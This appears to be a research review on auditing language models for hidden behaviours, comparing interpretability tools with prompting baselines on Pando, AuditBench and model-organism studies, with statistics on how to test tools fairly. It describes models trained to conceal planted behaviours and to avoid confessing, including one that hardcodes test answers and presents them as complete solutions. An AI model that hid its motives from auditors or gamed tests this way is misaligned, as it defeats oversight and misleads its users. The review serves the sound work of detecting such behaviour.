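The gain cannot be negative, because a predictor can ignore W. To find the upper limit, let q be the probability of "yes" before the predictor sees the tool's output and r the probability afterwards. The predictor chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |q − ½| before and ½ + |r − ½| after. The average gain is therefore at most the average of |r − q|. By Pinsker's inequality, |r − q| is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the tool changed the probabilities. The average divergence is the mutual information,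 and averaging before taking the square root cannot lower the limit, so the average gain is at most the square root of half the mutual information.

Suppose q is 0.6, and the tool's output moves it to 0.8 half the time and to 0.4 the other half. Without the tool, the predictor is right 60% of the time. With it, the predictor is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 70% on average, which is a gain of 0.10. The mutual information is about 0.086 (in natural-logarithm units), so the limit on the gain is √0.043 ≈ 0.21.

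Because the limit is this loose, it is most useful when I is zero or close to it. It also assumes a perfect predictor. A real investigator might miss a pattern in the ten decisions, so a tool that makes the pattern obvious could help even if it supplies no new information.

### Results with true, false and missing explanations

Pando also includes gradient attribution and circuit tracing. Gradient attribution calculates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the representation of each input word changed slightly, then adds up the results for each field. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that modifies this calculation. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the model influence each other and the answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

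| What GPT-5.1 sees | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus explanation from prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

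When explanations were true, prefilling did at least as well as every white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the two gradient methods scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the ten decisions alone. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups.

In the middle column, RelP scores 6.4 points higher than the ten decisions alone but 2.4 points lower than prefilling, so whether it appears to help depends on the baseline. Someone who left out the prefilling row could report this 6.4-point uplift as RelP's largest in the table, even though these models would have produced an explanation of their behavior if prompted.

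Better reasoning from the same ten decisions might also have produced some of the gradient methods' gains. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as gradient attribution. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was one. An investigator in a real audit would not know that.

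RelP was more useful when there were fewer decisions to learn from. For models with false or missing explanations, its lead over the baseline was about 10 points with three observed decisions, and it narrowed as the number of decisions increased. If an investigator can send the purchasing assistant thousands of requests, a gain measured with ten decisions may mostly disappear.

The measure of success also matters. The team used F1 to score how well the written rules identified the right fields, penalising both missing fields and wrong ones. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4, a much bigger gain than in accuracy. For rules with four fields, RelP led by 22.7 points in F1, while every method's accuracy was between about 57% and 61%. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, and ten examples are too few to work out what happens at each one. The F1 result is more relevant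 to an investigator who only wants to know whether the supplier's name affects the assistant's recommendation.

### Why the gradient methods did better

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of the tools show what a case is about, while the gradient methods show what the decision depends on. To test this, they used each tool to score the importance of five fields, including colour and brand, in 80 car-buying models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores was explained by the field itself, and how much by whether the hidden rule used that field.

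Whether the rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in gradient attribution's, but only 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which field was being scored (47%), so colour might score highly in every model, including those that ignore it. An investigator can already see from the text that the car has a colour. SAE features selected by their gradients avoided this problem but still contained almost no information about the rule.

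Poor presentation of the SAE output is an unlikely explanation, since five ways of choosing the features gave similar results. The team also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 designs for a better investigator. The agent tried SAE features and rejected them, and its best design beat RelP by only one or two points.

The Pando paper describes its setting as easy and argues that tools which fail there are unlikely to solve real audits. This is a fair warning for anyone using SAE features to reconstruct a decision rule, but it applies less well to other tasks. The task in Pando is to find which input fields determine an answer, and gradient methods measure something very close to that. In the reward-model game, the investigator has to name a motive that appears nowhere in the recipe request, so importance scores for the request's words would not reveal it. Pando also did not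 test NLAs or activation oracles.

Pando's baseline has no control over its ten cases, which puts it at a disadvantage to a good investigator. An auditor of the purchasing assistant can submit the same quotes twice, changing only the supplier's name. Five such pairs might expose the Oakmere preference more clearly than ten random requests combined with any tool in the table.

### Making the comparison fair

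Suppose the investigator wants to know whether an activation oracle is worth preparing for the purchasing assistant. To test this, the developer has built some model organisms with similar flaws.

Both groups of runs should work from the same queries as far as possible. If the oracle group sees an order above $50,000 and the baseline group doesn't, that order could explain the difference in their results. Pando avoids this by fixing the ten cases. In an open-ended game, investigators have to choose their own questions, but every run can start with the same set of transcripts, and each target model can appear equally often in both groups.

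Both groups also need the same total budget. Suppose each run has 25,000 tokens and the oracle's questions and answers use 10,000. The baseline group should be able to spend those 10,000 on more chat. If the oracle's tokens don't count toward the limit, the group using it has a budget of 35,000. *How to train your model organism* counts each request to an interpretability tool as two of its agent's turns. The number of attempts should also match. Ten combined runs with the oracle should be compared with ten combined runs without it, since combining runs took Bricken and colleagues' agent from 13% to 42%.

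Both groups should use the same investigator model, instructions and software, except that the group with the oracle is also told how to use it. The investigator may also need to practise with an unfamiliar tool before the test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took particular care over this. Their agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. The baseline agent saw only the transcript, while the others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The team repeated the test with agents from three model families and used another model to improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of the tools improved the predictions, and after that much tuning, poor use of the tools is unlikely to be the reason.

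The baseline should be the strongest prompting method available. For the purchasing assistant, that means at least prefilling, paired requests with one detail changed, and reading any written reasoning. If the real audit will include access to training data, the baseline should also include semantic search. The investigator should choose among these methods using a separate set of model organisms.

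A tool can also influence a report without improving it. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the tools' output changed the agent's predictions but produced no overall gain, which suggests that it made them worse about as often as it made them better. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports on 60 cases. Reports based on white-box evidence cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.87 for reports based on black-box evidence, but there were also about six times as many white-box pieces to cite. When the researchers shuffled the white-box evidence, the reports still cited an average of 9.65 pieces. Reviewers found the reports based on unshuffled white-box evidence less well grounded than the black-box reports in 53 of the 60 cases.

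The oracle test would therefore benefit from a third group that receives oracle answers from unrelated transcripts. Suppose the baseline group succeeds in 18 of 40 runs, the group with real oracle answers in 26 and the group with unrelated answers in 23. The real answers raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the unrelated answers raise it by 12.5, perhaps because reading any answer prompts the investigator to ask more questions. Only the remaining 7.5 points can be credited to what the oracle found in the activations.

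Even the 20 points could be chance. With 40 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 41. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a gain like the NLA's, from 3% to 13%, n is about 112. For a gain from 45% to 55%, it is about 390, because results vary more from run to run when success is near 50%. At three to eight hours per run, the smaller test takes between 670 and 1,800 hours of agent time, although the runs can take place in parallel.

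## Checking whether cheap scores predict audit success

A quick score could replace most of these long auditing games if tools that score better also lead to better audits. We can check this with AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured both how often an agent succeeds with each tool and how informative the tool's output is without an agent.

### The targets and the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A third responds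 to programming problems that have no solution by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a complete solution.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. For the transcript-trained models, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document-trained models, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

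The document-trained models confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary from March 2026. The team therefore had another model extract confessions and rewrote the replies to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target model to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, which cut the confession rates to 1% or 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 target models.

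The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 runs per target in each of 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 added tools. Five of the tools are white-box: SAE features, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The other seven are black-box. Three of these are prefilling, text completion (the target continues raw text outside any chat) and user sampling (the target writes the user's message instead of the assistant's). Another three are scaffolded versions of the same tools, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. The seventh gives the agent conversations from Petri, an automated tester.

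### What the agents achieved

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The scaffolded tools did best, at 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques were no better than chat. Honesty steering lowered success to 22.3%.

These averages combine very different targets. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models.

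White-box tools also worked best on the easier targets. On document-trained models with SFT, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On transcript-trained models it was about 34% either way. On the hardest models to audit, which combined transcript training with KTO, extra tools often made the agent worse. This is disappointing for interpretability, because the training against confession used only prompts and prefilled replies and so should have hurt the black-box tools more.

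The strongest white-box tools were the oracle and steering with a "prefill vector", each of which beat chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The prefill vector is the average difference between activations after an opening that invites a confession and after a bland one. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

Some of the white-box gain may come from tuning. The team adjusted its tools on 12 of the 56 targets, and six of those are among the 14 document-trained models with SFT, where the white-box tools looked best. The other six are transcript-trained models with SFT, where white-box tools did not help, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

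Zhong and colleagues also apply their objection about models that would have answered anyway to AuditBench, which lets the agent ask unlimited questions. Chat alone reliably exposes flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, so those targets provide little information about the tools.

### Scoring tool output without an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues developed two tests that take little compute, which they call static evaluations. In the single-turn test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a batch of a tool's output in one prompt and makes ten guesses, which the team grades the same way as the agent's guesses. In the strong-evidence test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the true behaviour and judges each piece of output separately. A piece passes if it essentially reveals the behaviour, or if it points close enough to the right area that a follow-up would probably uncover it. The tool's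 score is the share of targets on which at least 10% of the pieces pass.

The strong-evidence test is easier to pass in one respect, because the judge doesn't have to think of the hypothesis. In the purchasing assistant's case, output about procurement and favouritism might pass even if nobody reading it without knowing the hypothesis would think of Oakmere.

The paper plots the static scores as bar charts and uses examples to discuss their mismatch with the agents' results, but it doesn't calculate a correlation. Some mismatch was likely from the start because the static tests often used different output from what the agents received.

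| Tool | Output in the static tests | Output the agent receives | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50 replies to fixed questions | Replies to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | 50 replies with fixed openings | Replies with openings it writes | About 35% |
| User sampling | 50 generated user messages | One generated message per request | About 35% |
| Text completion | 50 continuations of the word "Dear" | Continuations of any text it writes | About 35% |
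| Petri | 50 summaries of conversations | The same summaries, and the conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 50 steered replies to fixed questions | Steered and normal replies to its own messages | 22.3% |
| Prefill-vector steering | 50 steered replies to fixed questions | Steered and normal replies to its own messages | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions from one prompt, "What is your goal?" | Descriptions from 50 prompts | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
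| SAE | Features from the same single prompt | Features from 50 prompts | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | Tokens from the same single prompt | Tokens from 50 prompts | Little benefit |

The table omits the three scaffolded tools because they have no static procedure of their own. Text completion has one static score, from continuing "Dear", but the agent succeeds in about 35% of runs when it uses the tool by hand and 58% when it uses the scaffolded version. The static tests therefore do not measure this improvement, which is the largest in AuditBench.

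The two tests can also disagree with each other. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applied both to the output of an NLA, using the 56 targets and 28 more that had no training against confession. An NLA produces too much text to use in full, so the post compared ways of choosing tokens. Random choice did best on the single-turn test, but on the strong-evidence test the best choice was the tokens whose descriptions were worst at rebuilding the activation, which is another reason not to select descriptions by reconstruction. For those tokens, KTO reduced the single-turn score from 0.40 to zero but the strong-evidence score only from 0.18 to 0.08. With five runs per target, some of this is noise, but tuning an NLA on one test could easily lead to different settings than tuning it on the other.

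### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues give three causes for what they call the "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent does no better with it.

Agents use the tools too little or use them badly. Even when told to use user sampling often, the agent typically called it five to ten times and then went back to ordinary chat. With prefilling, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model supplies the variety.

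Misleading output also takes time away from better approaches. Under honesty steering, target models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these instead of continuing with questions that might have worked. Agents using Petri also missed behaviours they normally found by chatting, because they relied on Petri's conversations instead.

The remaining cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. For example, on the document-trained model with SFT that opposes AI regulation, the agent never found the bias with chat alone. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 3 of 16 runs. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE listed "competitive programming problem input/output format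 specifications", which is close to the behaviour. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, when it needed to give the model a problem with no solution and read the code it wrote.

The regulation case is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks. If the SAE made no difference, three successes in 32 runs would all fall among the SAE runs about 11% of the time. The team also tuned its tools on a set of 12 models that included this one but not the hardcoding behaviour. Other tools did much better on the same target, with the oracle succeeding in 14 of 16 runs and scaffolded user sampling in all 16. Still, the SAE plausibly helped, because the agent got from the SAE's features to the right questions.

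*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a different tool, a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The add-on was trained using hundreds of model organisms with known behaviours. On AuditBench it produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 targets (89%), but an agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs. The two figures measure different things, since a target counts towards the 89% even if most of its descriptions are wrong. That probably helps explain the gap, because the agent has to decide which descriptions to believe.

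Shenoy and colleagues' tool scored 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The best tool in the latest AuditBench results scores 58.0%, so that lead may have mostly disappeared. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that about 11% of the KTO training examples were faulty and taught the models to invent user replies, so they retrained those models and repeated every experiment. Correcting the target models can change measured audit success by several points.

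### Stronger investigators and better-built tools

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the models a developer would use for an important audit today. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffold choice to matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might use prefilling properly without a helper, ignore more false confessions, and think of testing the hardcoding model with an impossible problem.

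But a stronger agent would also get more out of chat. Suppose it raises success with chat from 35% to 70%, and success with the oracle from 40% to 72%. The oracle's uplift over chat then drops from five points to two, even though the agent makes better use of the oracle.

The best evidence about stronger investigators comes from Karvonen and colleagues, whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No tool helped these agents predict the effects of prompt edits. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A stronger investigator can make better guesses about a missing link, but the tool has not supplied it. Unlike AuditBench, Karvonen and colleagues used behaviours that nobody had planted,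 and they told the agent which behaviour to consider.

Improving the tool can matter more than improving the agent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a new version and tested it on the document-trained targets. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs with the new version, about twice the 42% to 44% without steering. With the original version, success was lower than without steering, at 35% to 39%.

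The two versions of honesty steering give reason for caution about relying on easily computed scores. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated their honesty direction from a single pair of replies and set its strength partly by how often a judge counted the steered replies as strong evidence. The resulting tool lowered audit success by 13 points. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that the newer team used 50 scenarios and changed only the activations that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. The team chose the layer and strength using a different easily computed score, a language model's ratings of the honesty and coherence of replies from a model instructed to deceive. That score may be a better guide to audit success, but the data, layer and steering method also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the score.

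The post gives about a 90% probability that the new steering works very well in pre-deployment audits. That seems high, because the tool's reported AuditBench results cover only document-trained targets, and scaffolded text completion also exceeds 80% on those targets.

### How medicine tests a surrogate

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a drug prevents deaths without waiting years to find out. They can measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, as long as a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival. Knowing that patients with a worse surrogate die sooner doesn't establish this. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress those heartbeats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested such drugs in the late 1980s, more patients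 died on two of them than on a placebo.

Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. For audits, this becomes

P(success | score, tool) = P(success | score)

If static scores predict audit success, an investigator should be equally likely to succeed with any two tools that have the same score. Text completion fails this test in AuditBench. It has one static score, but the agent's success rate is 35% or 58%, depending on whether the agent has the scaffold. A separate static test for the scaffolded version might fix this particular failure.

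In *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) distinguish between whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can only examine the second by comparing many trials. In an audit, target models correspond to patients and tools correspond to treatments. A static score might therefore predict which targets an investigator will succeed on with a given tool, without predicting which tool is better.

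Here is an invented example with two tools and four targets. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Oracle: static score | Oracle: audit success | SAE: static score | SAE: audit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

For each tool, the static score perfectly predicts success across the four targets. But on every target, the oracle scores higher than the SAE and succeeds less often. An investigator who chose the oracle for its average score of 60, against 40 for the SAE, would succeed 50% of the time instead of 60%. The example also fails Prentice's criterion, because a score of 50 corresponds to 40% success for the oracle and 70% for the SAE.

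If a researcher pooled all eight pairs of numbers, the correlation between score and success would be 0.80. That correlation would come entirely from some targets being easier than others, so it would not support the static score. The same could easily happen with AuditBench, where document-trained models are easier to audit with most tools. A developer who reports that a score "correlates with audit success" should therefore say whether the correlation is across targets or across tools.

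Correlation across targets does have a use. If low static scores reliably go with failed audits for one tool, an investigator can tell when that tool is likely to let them down. Choosing between tools requires the other relationship, which a researcher can estimate by fitting

Uⱼ = a + b·Sⱼ + eⱼ

Uⱼ is the uplift of tool j over chat, Sⱼ is the difference between its static score and chat's, and eⱼ is the error. If b is positive and the errors are small, the static score is a good basis for choosing a tool. Each tool contributes only one point to this fit, however many targets and runs went into that point.

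### How many tools and targets a test needs

AuditBench has five white-box tools, so a positive Spearman correlation between static score and audit success would meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05 only if both ranked the tools in exactly the same order. Suppose the two orders differ by one swap of neighbouring tools, which gives a coefficient of 0.9. Five tools can be ordered in 120 ways. One of these matches perfectly and four differ by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order would reach 0.9 or higher with probability 5/120. Counting equally strong reversed orders doubles this to 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the threshold.

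Passing that threshold would only show that the relationship is probably not zero, which is a low standard for a score that is supposed to replace audits. It is more useful to ask how often the tool with the higher score would be the better tool. If scores and uplifts roughly follow a normal distribution and have a correlation r, the answer is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of r = 0.8 means that the static score picks the better of two tools about 80% of the time, but the uncertainty around r is large. The usual approximation converts r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n tools. Even if all 12 AuditBench tools had their own static scores and the correlation were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.42 to 0.94, so the static score might pick the better tool anywhere from 64% to 89% of the time. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.6, which corresponds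 to about 70%, would take 27 tools at the same correlation.

Those 27 would have to resemble the tools that investigators choose between. Testing 27 settings of one SAE could show whether a score is good for tuning SAEs, but would show very little about whether it helps investigators choose between an SAE and an oracle.

The number of targets matters because the uplifts contain errors of their own. With m unrelated targets and k runs per target in each configuration, the standard error of a tool's uplift is roughly

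√{[τ² + 2p(1 − p)/k] / m}

where τ is how much the true uplift varies between targets and p is the typical success rate. Suppose τ is 30 percentage points and p is 40%. With 56 targets and 16 runs on each, the standard error is 4.6 points. Doubling the runs reduces it only to 4.3. Doubling the targets and halving the runs on each reduces it to 3.7 with no extra runs at all, so a team with a fixed budget should spend it on more targets.

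Each behaviour appears in four of AuditBench's 56 targets, so the targets are not independent. In the extreme case where a tool's uplift is the same for all four versions of a behaviour, the standard error rises to 8.3 points. That is too large to rank tools reliably if their true uplifts typically differ by about 10 points. Using about 48 targets with unrelated behaviours would reduce the error to 5 points. Even then, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.72, so 27 tools is a minimum.

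Some model organisms may also be unusable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller targets, which are versions of Qwen3-14B. Only seven met its criteria, set in advance, of showing their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. At that rate, a team would have to train about 90 model organisms to get 48 usable ones, although larger models may do better.

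With 27 tools plus chat alone, 48 targets and 16 runs per combination, the test takes 21,504 investigations, less than twice as many as AuditBench ran. A large developer could afford the investigations, but building 27 good tools and 48 distinct model organisms would be harder. The result would apply only to investigators similar to the one in the test.

An investigator choosing tools for the purchasing assistant this month can still use static tests to catch broken ones. If an oracle's answers about a model organism with a planted supplier preference never mention suppliers or favouritism, the oracle may be reading the wrong layer or prompts, and this check takes only minutes. If the oracle and the SAE both produce relevant hints, their static scores are a poor way to choose between them. A small auditing game with the same agent that will carry out the audit is a better use of the remaining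 time.

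## Checking whether results on planted behaviours carry over to other models

The way the developer trains model organisms for a small auditing game can affect which tool performs best. Suppose the developer trains a copy of the purchasing assistant on 1,000 replies that favour an invented supplier, and an activation oracle finds the preference in 12 of 20 runs while the logit lens finds it in 8. The real Oakmere preference came from flawed records scattered through a much larger training set. If the short, concentrated training left traces that oracles pick up especially well, the oracle's lead is weak evidence about which tool would find the Oakmere preference.

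AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that results on planted behaviours carry over to other models, since its white-box tools helped mainly on document-trained models. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not make the behaviours equally frequent in their two groups of models, so the tools may have done better on the document-trained models because the behaviours were more obvious there.

### One behaviour planted in seven ways

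In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of that problem. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some of the resulting models give false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Others favour Italian dishes in conversations about food, and others bring up submarines in military discussions.

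Six of the seven training methods add the behaviour after the model's ordinary training. They use example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed half and half with unrelated text. A preference pair contains two replies to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The remaining method, integrated training, repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original training with the behaviour added to the data. That stage uses about 378,000 pairs, and the team changed or added fewer than 2.5% of them. The suite has 61 models, including some reruns.

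A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that rarely does, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a behaviour were about equally frequent. On relevant prompts, the false cake advice appeared in roughly 30% of replies, the Italian preference in 12% and the submarines in 75%. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of replies on average. The team also had a language model read replies to unrelated prompts and guess the behaviour. It often guessed correctly for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the main results leave out all document-trained submarine models.

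The four tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, the team applied every tool to activation differences, meaning the model organism's activations minus those of a reference model. For OLMo, the reference was the model before preference training. For oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the behaviour had to name it. For the lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour picked out the related words, and the score was those words' share of the probability. These scales aren't comparable, so the study can't rank the four tools, but it can show whether each tool's score depends on the training method.

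Oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time after integrated training. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with every behaviour and both base models. For the Italian food behaviour, however, the integrated model was not among the hardest for the logit lens. A benchmark that used only integrated models could therefore make the logit lens look better relative to oracles than a benchmark that used only models trained on conversations.

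Beyond that, Szablewski and colleagues found few stable patterns. Mixing in unrelated text, which people often recommend to make model organisms more realistic, lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The source of the training data also mattered. Submarine models trained on newly generated conversations were harder to read than those trained on rewritten existing ones, even though both mentioned submarines about equally often.

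Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference to the tools' scores, so a developer who trains the same model organism three times and gets the same result each time has not shown that the result carries over to other models. However, this evidence comes only from the cake models, and the tools did so poorly on most of them that the scores had little room to vary.

### Why integrated training and distillation lower the scores

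The OLMo reference model predates the preference stage for every training method, so the activation differences include the effects of that ordinary training in all of the models. Ordinary training therefore probably doesn't explain why integrated models are hard to read.

Concentrated training is a more likely explanation. The other six methods trained OLMo on between about 200 and 13,500 examples, usually with at least four times the learning rate of the integrated runs. When half or all of the examples concern submarines, nearly every update changes the model in a similar direction, and the effect may show up even when the model is writing a bedtime story. In integrated training, the submarine examples are spread among hundreds of thousands of pairs about other things. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from even earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but they have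 not tested this.

Distillation lowered the scores further. The team had each model organism answer prompts, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on its answers. Oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these "students", compared with 41.1% on the models trained directly. Accuracy on students was 28.9% when their teachers had been trained on conversations, 21.7% when they had been trained on documents and 5.6% when they had been trained on preference pairs.

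The paper suggests that the original training texts are stylistically odd and leave a trace of their own. A student never sees those texts because it learns only from the teacher's ordinary replies, in which the behaviour appears alongside everything else the teacher normally writes. This explanation fits most of the results, but oracles could easily read students whose teacher had only been prompted to show the behaviour. This may be because some of those students also showed the behaviour in up to 3.2% of replies to unrelated prompts.

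A low score doesn't by itself make a model organism realistic. Integrated training seems more realistic than distillation because it resembles how the Oakmere flaw arose. Distillation is realistic if the purchasing assistant learned from another model's replies. Otherwise, it is mainly a way to get a hard test with little compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end GPUs, while the ordinary runs took about half an hour on one. All of this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, which may be too small to show the kinds of deception auditors worry about most.

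### Model organisms that training has damaged

Training can also make a model organism worse at everything else. *How to train your model organism* gives the example of a cake-baking model that repeats itself when asked an ordinary question. The behaviour rate would not reveal this, so the paper adds four checks against the original model:

- accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- chat quality on MT-Bench, which a language model grades;
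- whether a judge can tell the model's written mathematical reasoning from the original's;
- whether the activation differences openly reveal the planted behaviour.

For the check on reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), where d is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right half the time does no better than guessing, which gives a perfect score of 1. At 77% accuracy, the score is 0.46.

The team applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, all from the group trained to give no explanations. Chat quality was 14% below the original Gemma model's, and the reasoning score was about 0.47. The team then retrained all 80 with DPO, keeping each hidden rule and requiring at least 95% accuracy on it. Afterwards, chat quality was about 6% below the original's, and the judge could identify the retrained models' reasoning 53% to 58% of the time.

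Next, the team repeated Pando's test with nine methods on both sets of models. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four checks explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the size of the hidden rule explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker relationship that disappeared when the team left out any one of certain models. The other seven methods showed no reliable relationship.

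Comparing changes was important because simply comparing the original 80 models was misleading. Investigators did better on the more capable models with almost every tool, but so did investigators who saw only ten of a model's decisions and had no other contact with it, so its general knowledge could not have helped them. The pattern arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model's capabilities when a developer trains them into it. The relationship vanished once the team accounted for how well a single field could reproduce each rule. A developer could easily make the same mistake by comparing an assistant that favours one supplier with another that follows a complicated pricing rule.

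The team also tested 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. When the logit lens read raw activations, without subtracting a reference model's, its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92) and 0.61 with chat quality. When it read activation differences instead, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.01. Oracles showed no clear relationship in either setting.

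Most of the 0.76 reflects the difference between DPO and training by imitation. A randomly chosen DPO model beat a randomly chosen imitation-trained one on the logit lens 96% of the time, and on general knowledge 90% of the time. DPO might therefore improve logit lens results and general knowledge separately. If so, repairing a damaged model by other means wouldn't make it easier to read.

A third set of models gives more reason to doubt that results carry over. *How to train your model organism* planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers medical questions. Among models with the race bias, those with better chat quality tended to produce slightly more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.29). For gender and age the correlations were −0.40 and −0.49, so models with better chat quality tended to be harder to read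 with the lens.

### How far the two papers conflict

More realistic training often makes a behaviour harder for tools to detect, yet models closer to their base are easier to read. These findings seem to conflict partly because the papers use "realistic" in different senses. Szablewski and colleagues focus on how the behaviour got into the model, while *How to train your model organism* focuses on what else the training changed. A model can be realistic in both senses. The integrated cake model scored 5.59 for chat quality, about the same as the original OLMo model's 5.34, while a cake model trained on mixed conversations scored 3.85. So a model with almost no damage can still be among the hardest to read with an oracle. This is consistent with the second paper, which found no link between general ability and the oracle's success.

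The papers also emphasise different uses of the logit lens. Szablewski and colleagues report both uses for their OLMo submarine models. The table gives the share of the lens's probability on related words, at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Activation differences | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 3.4% | 0.08% |
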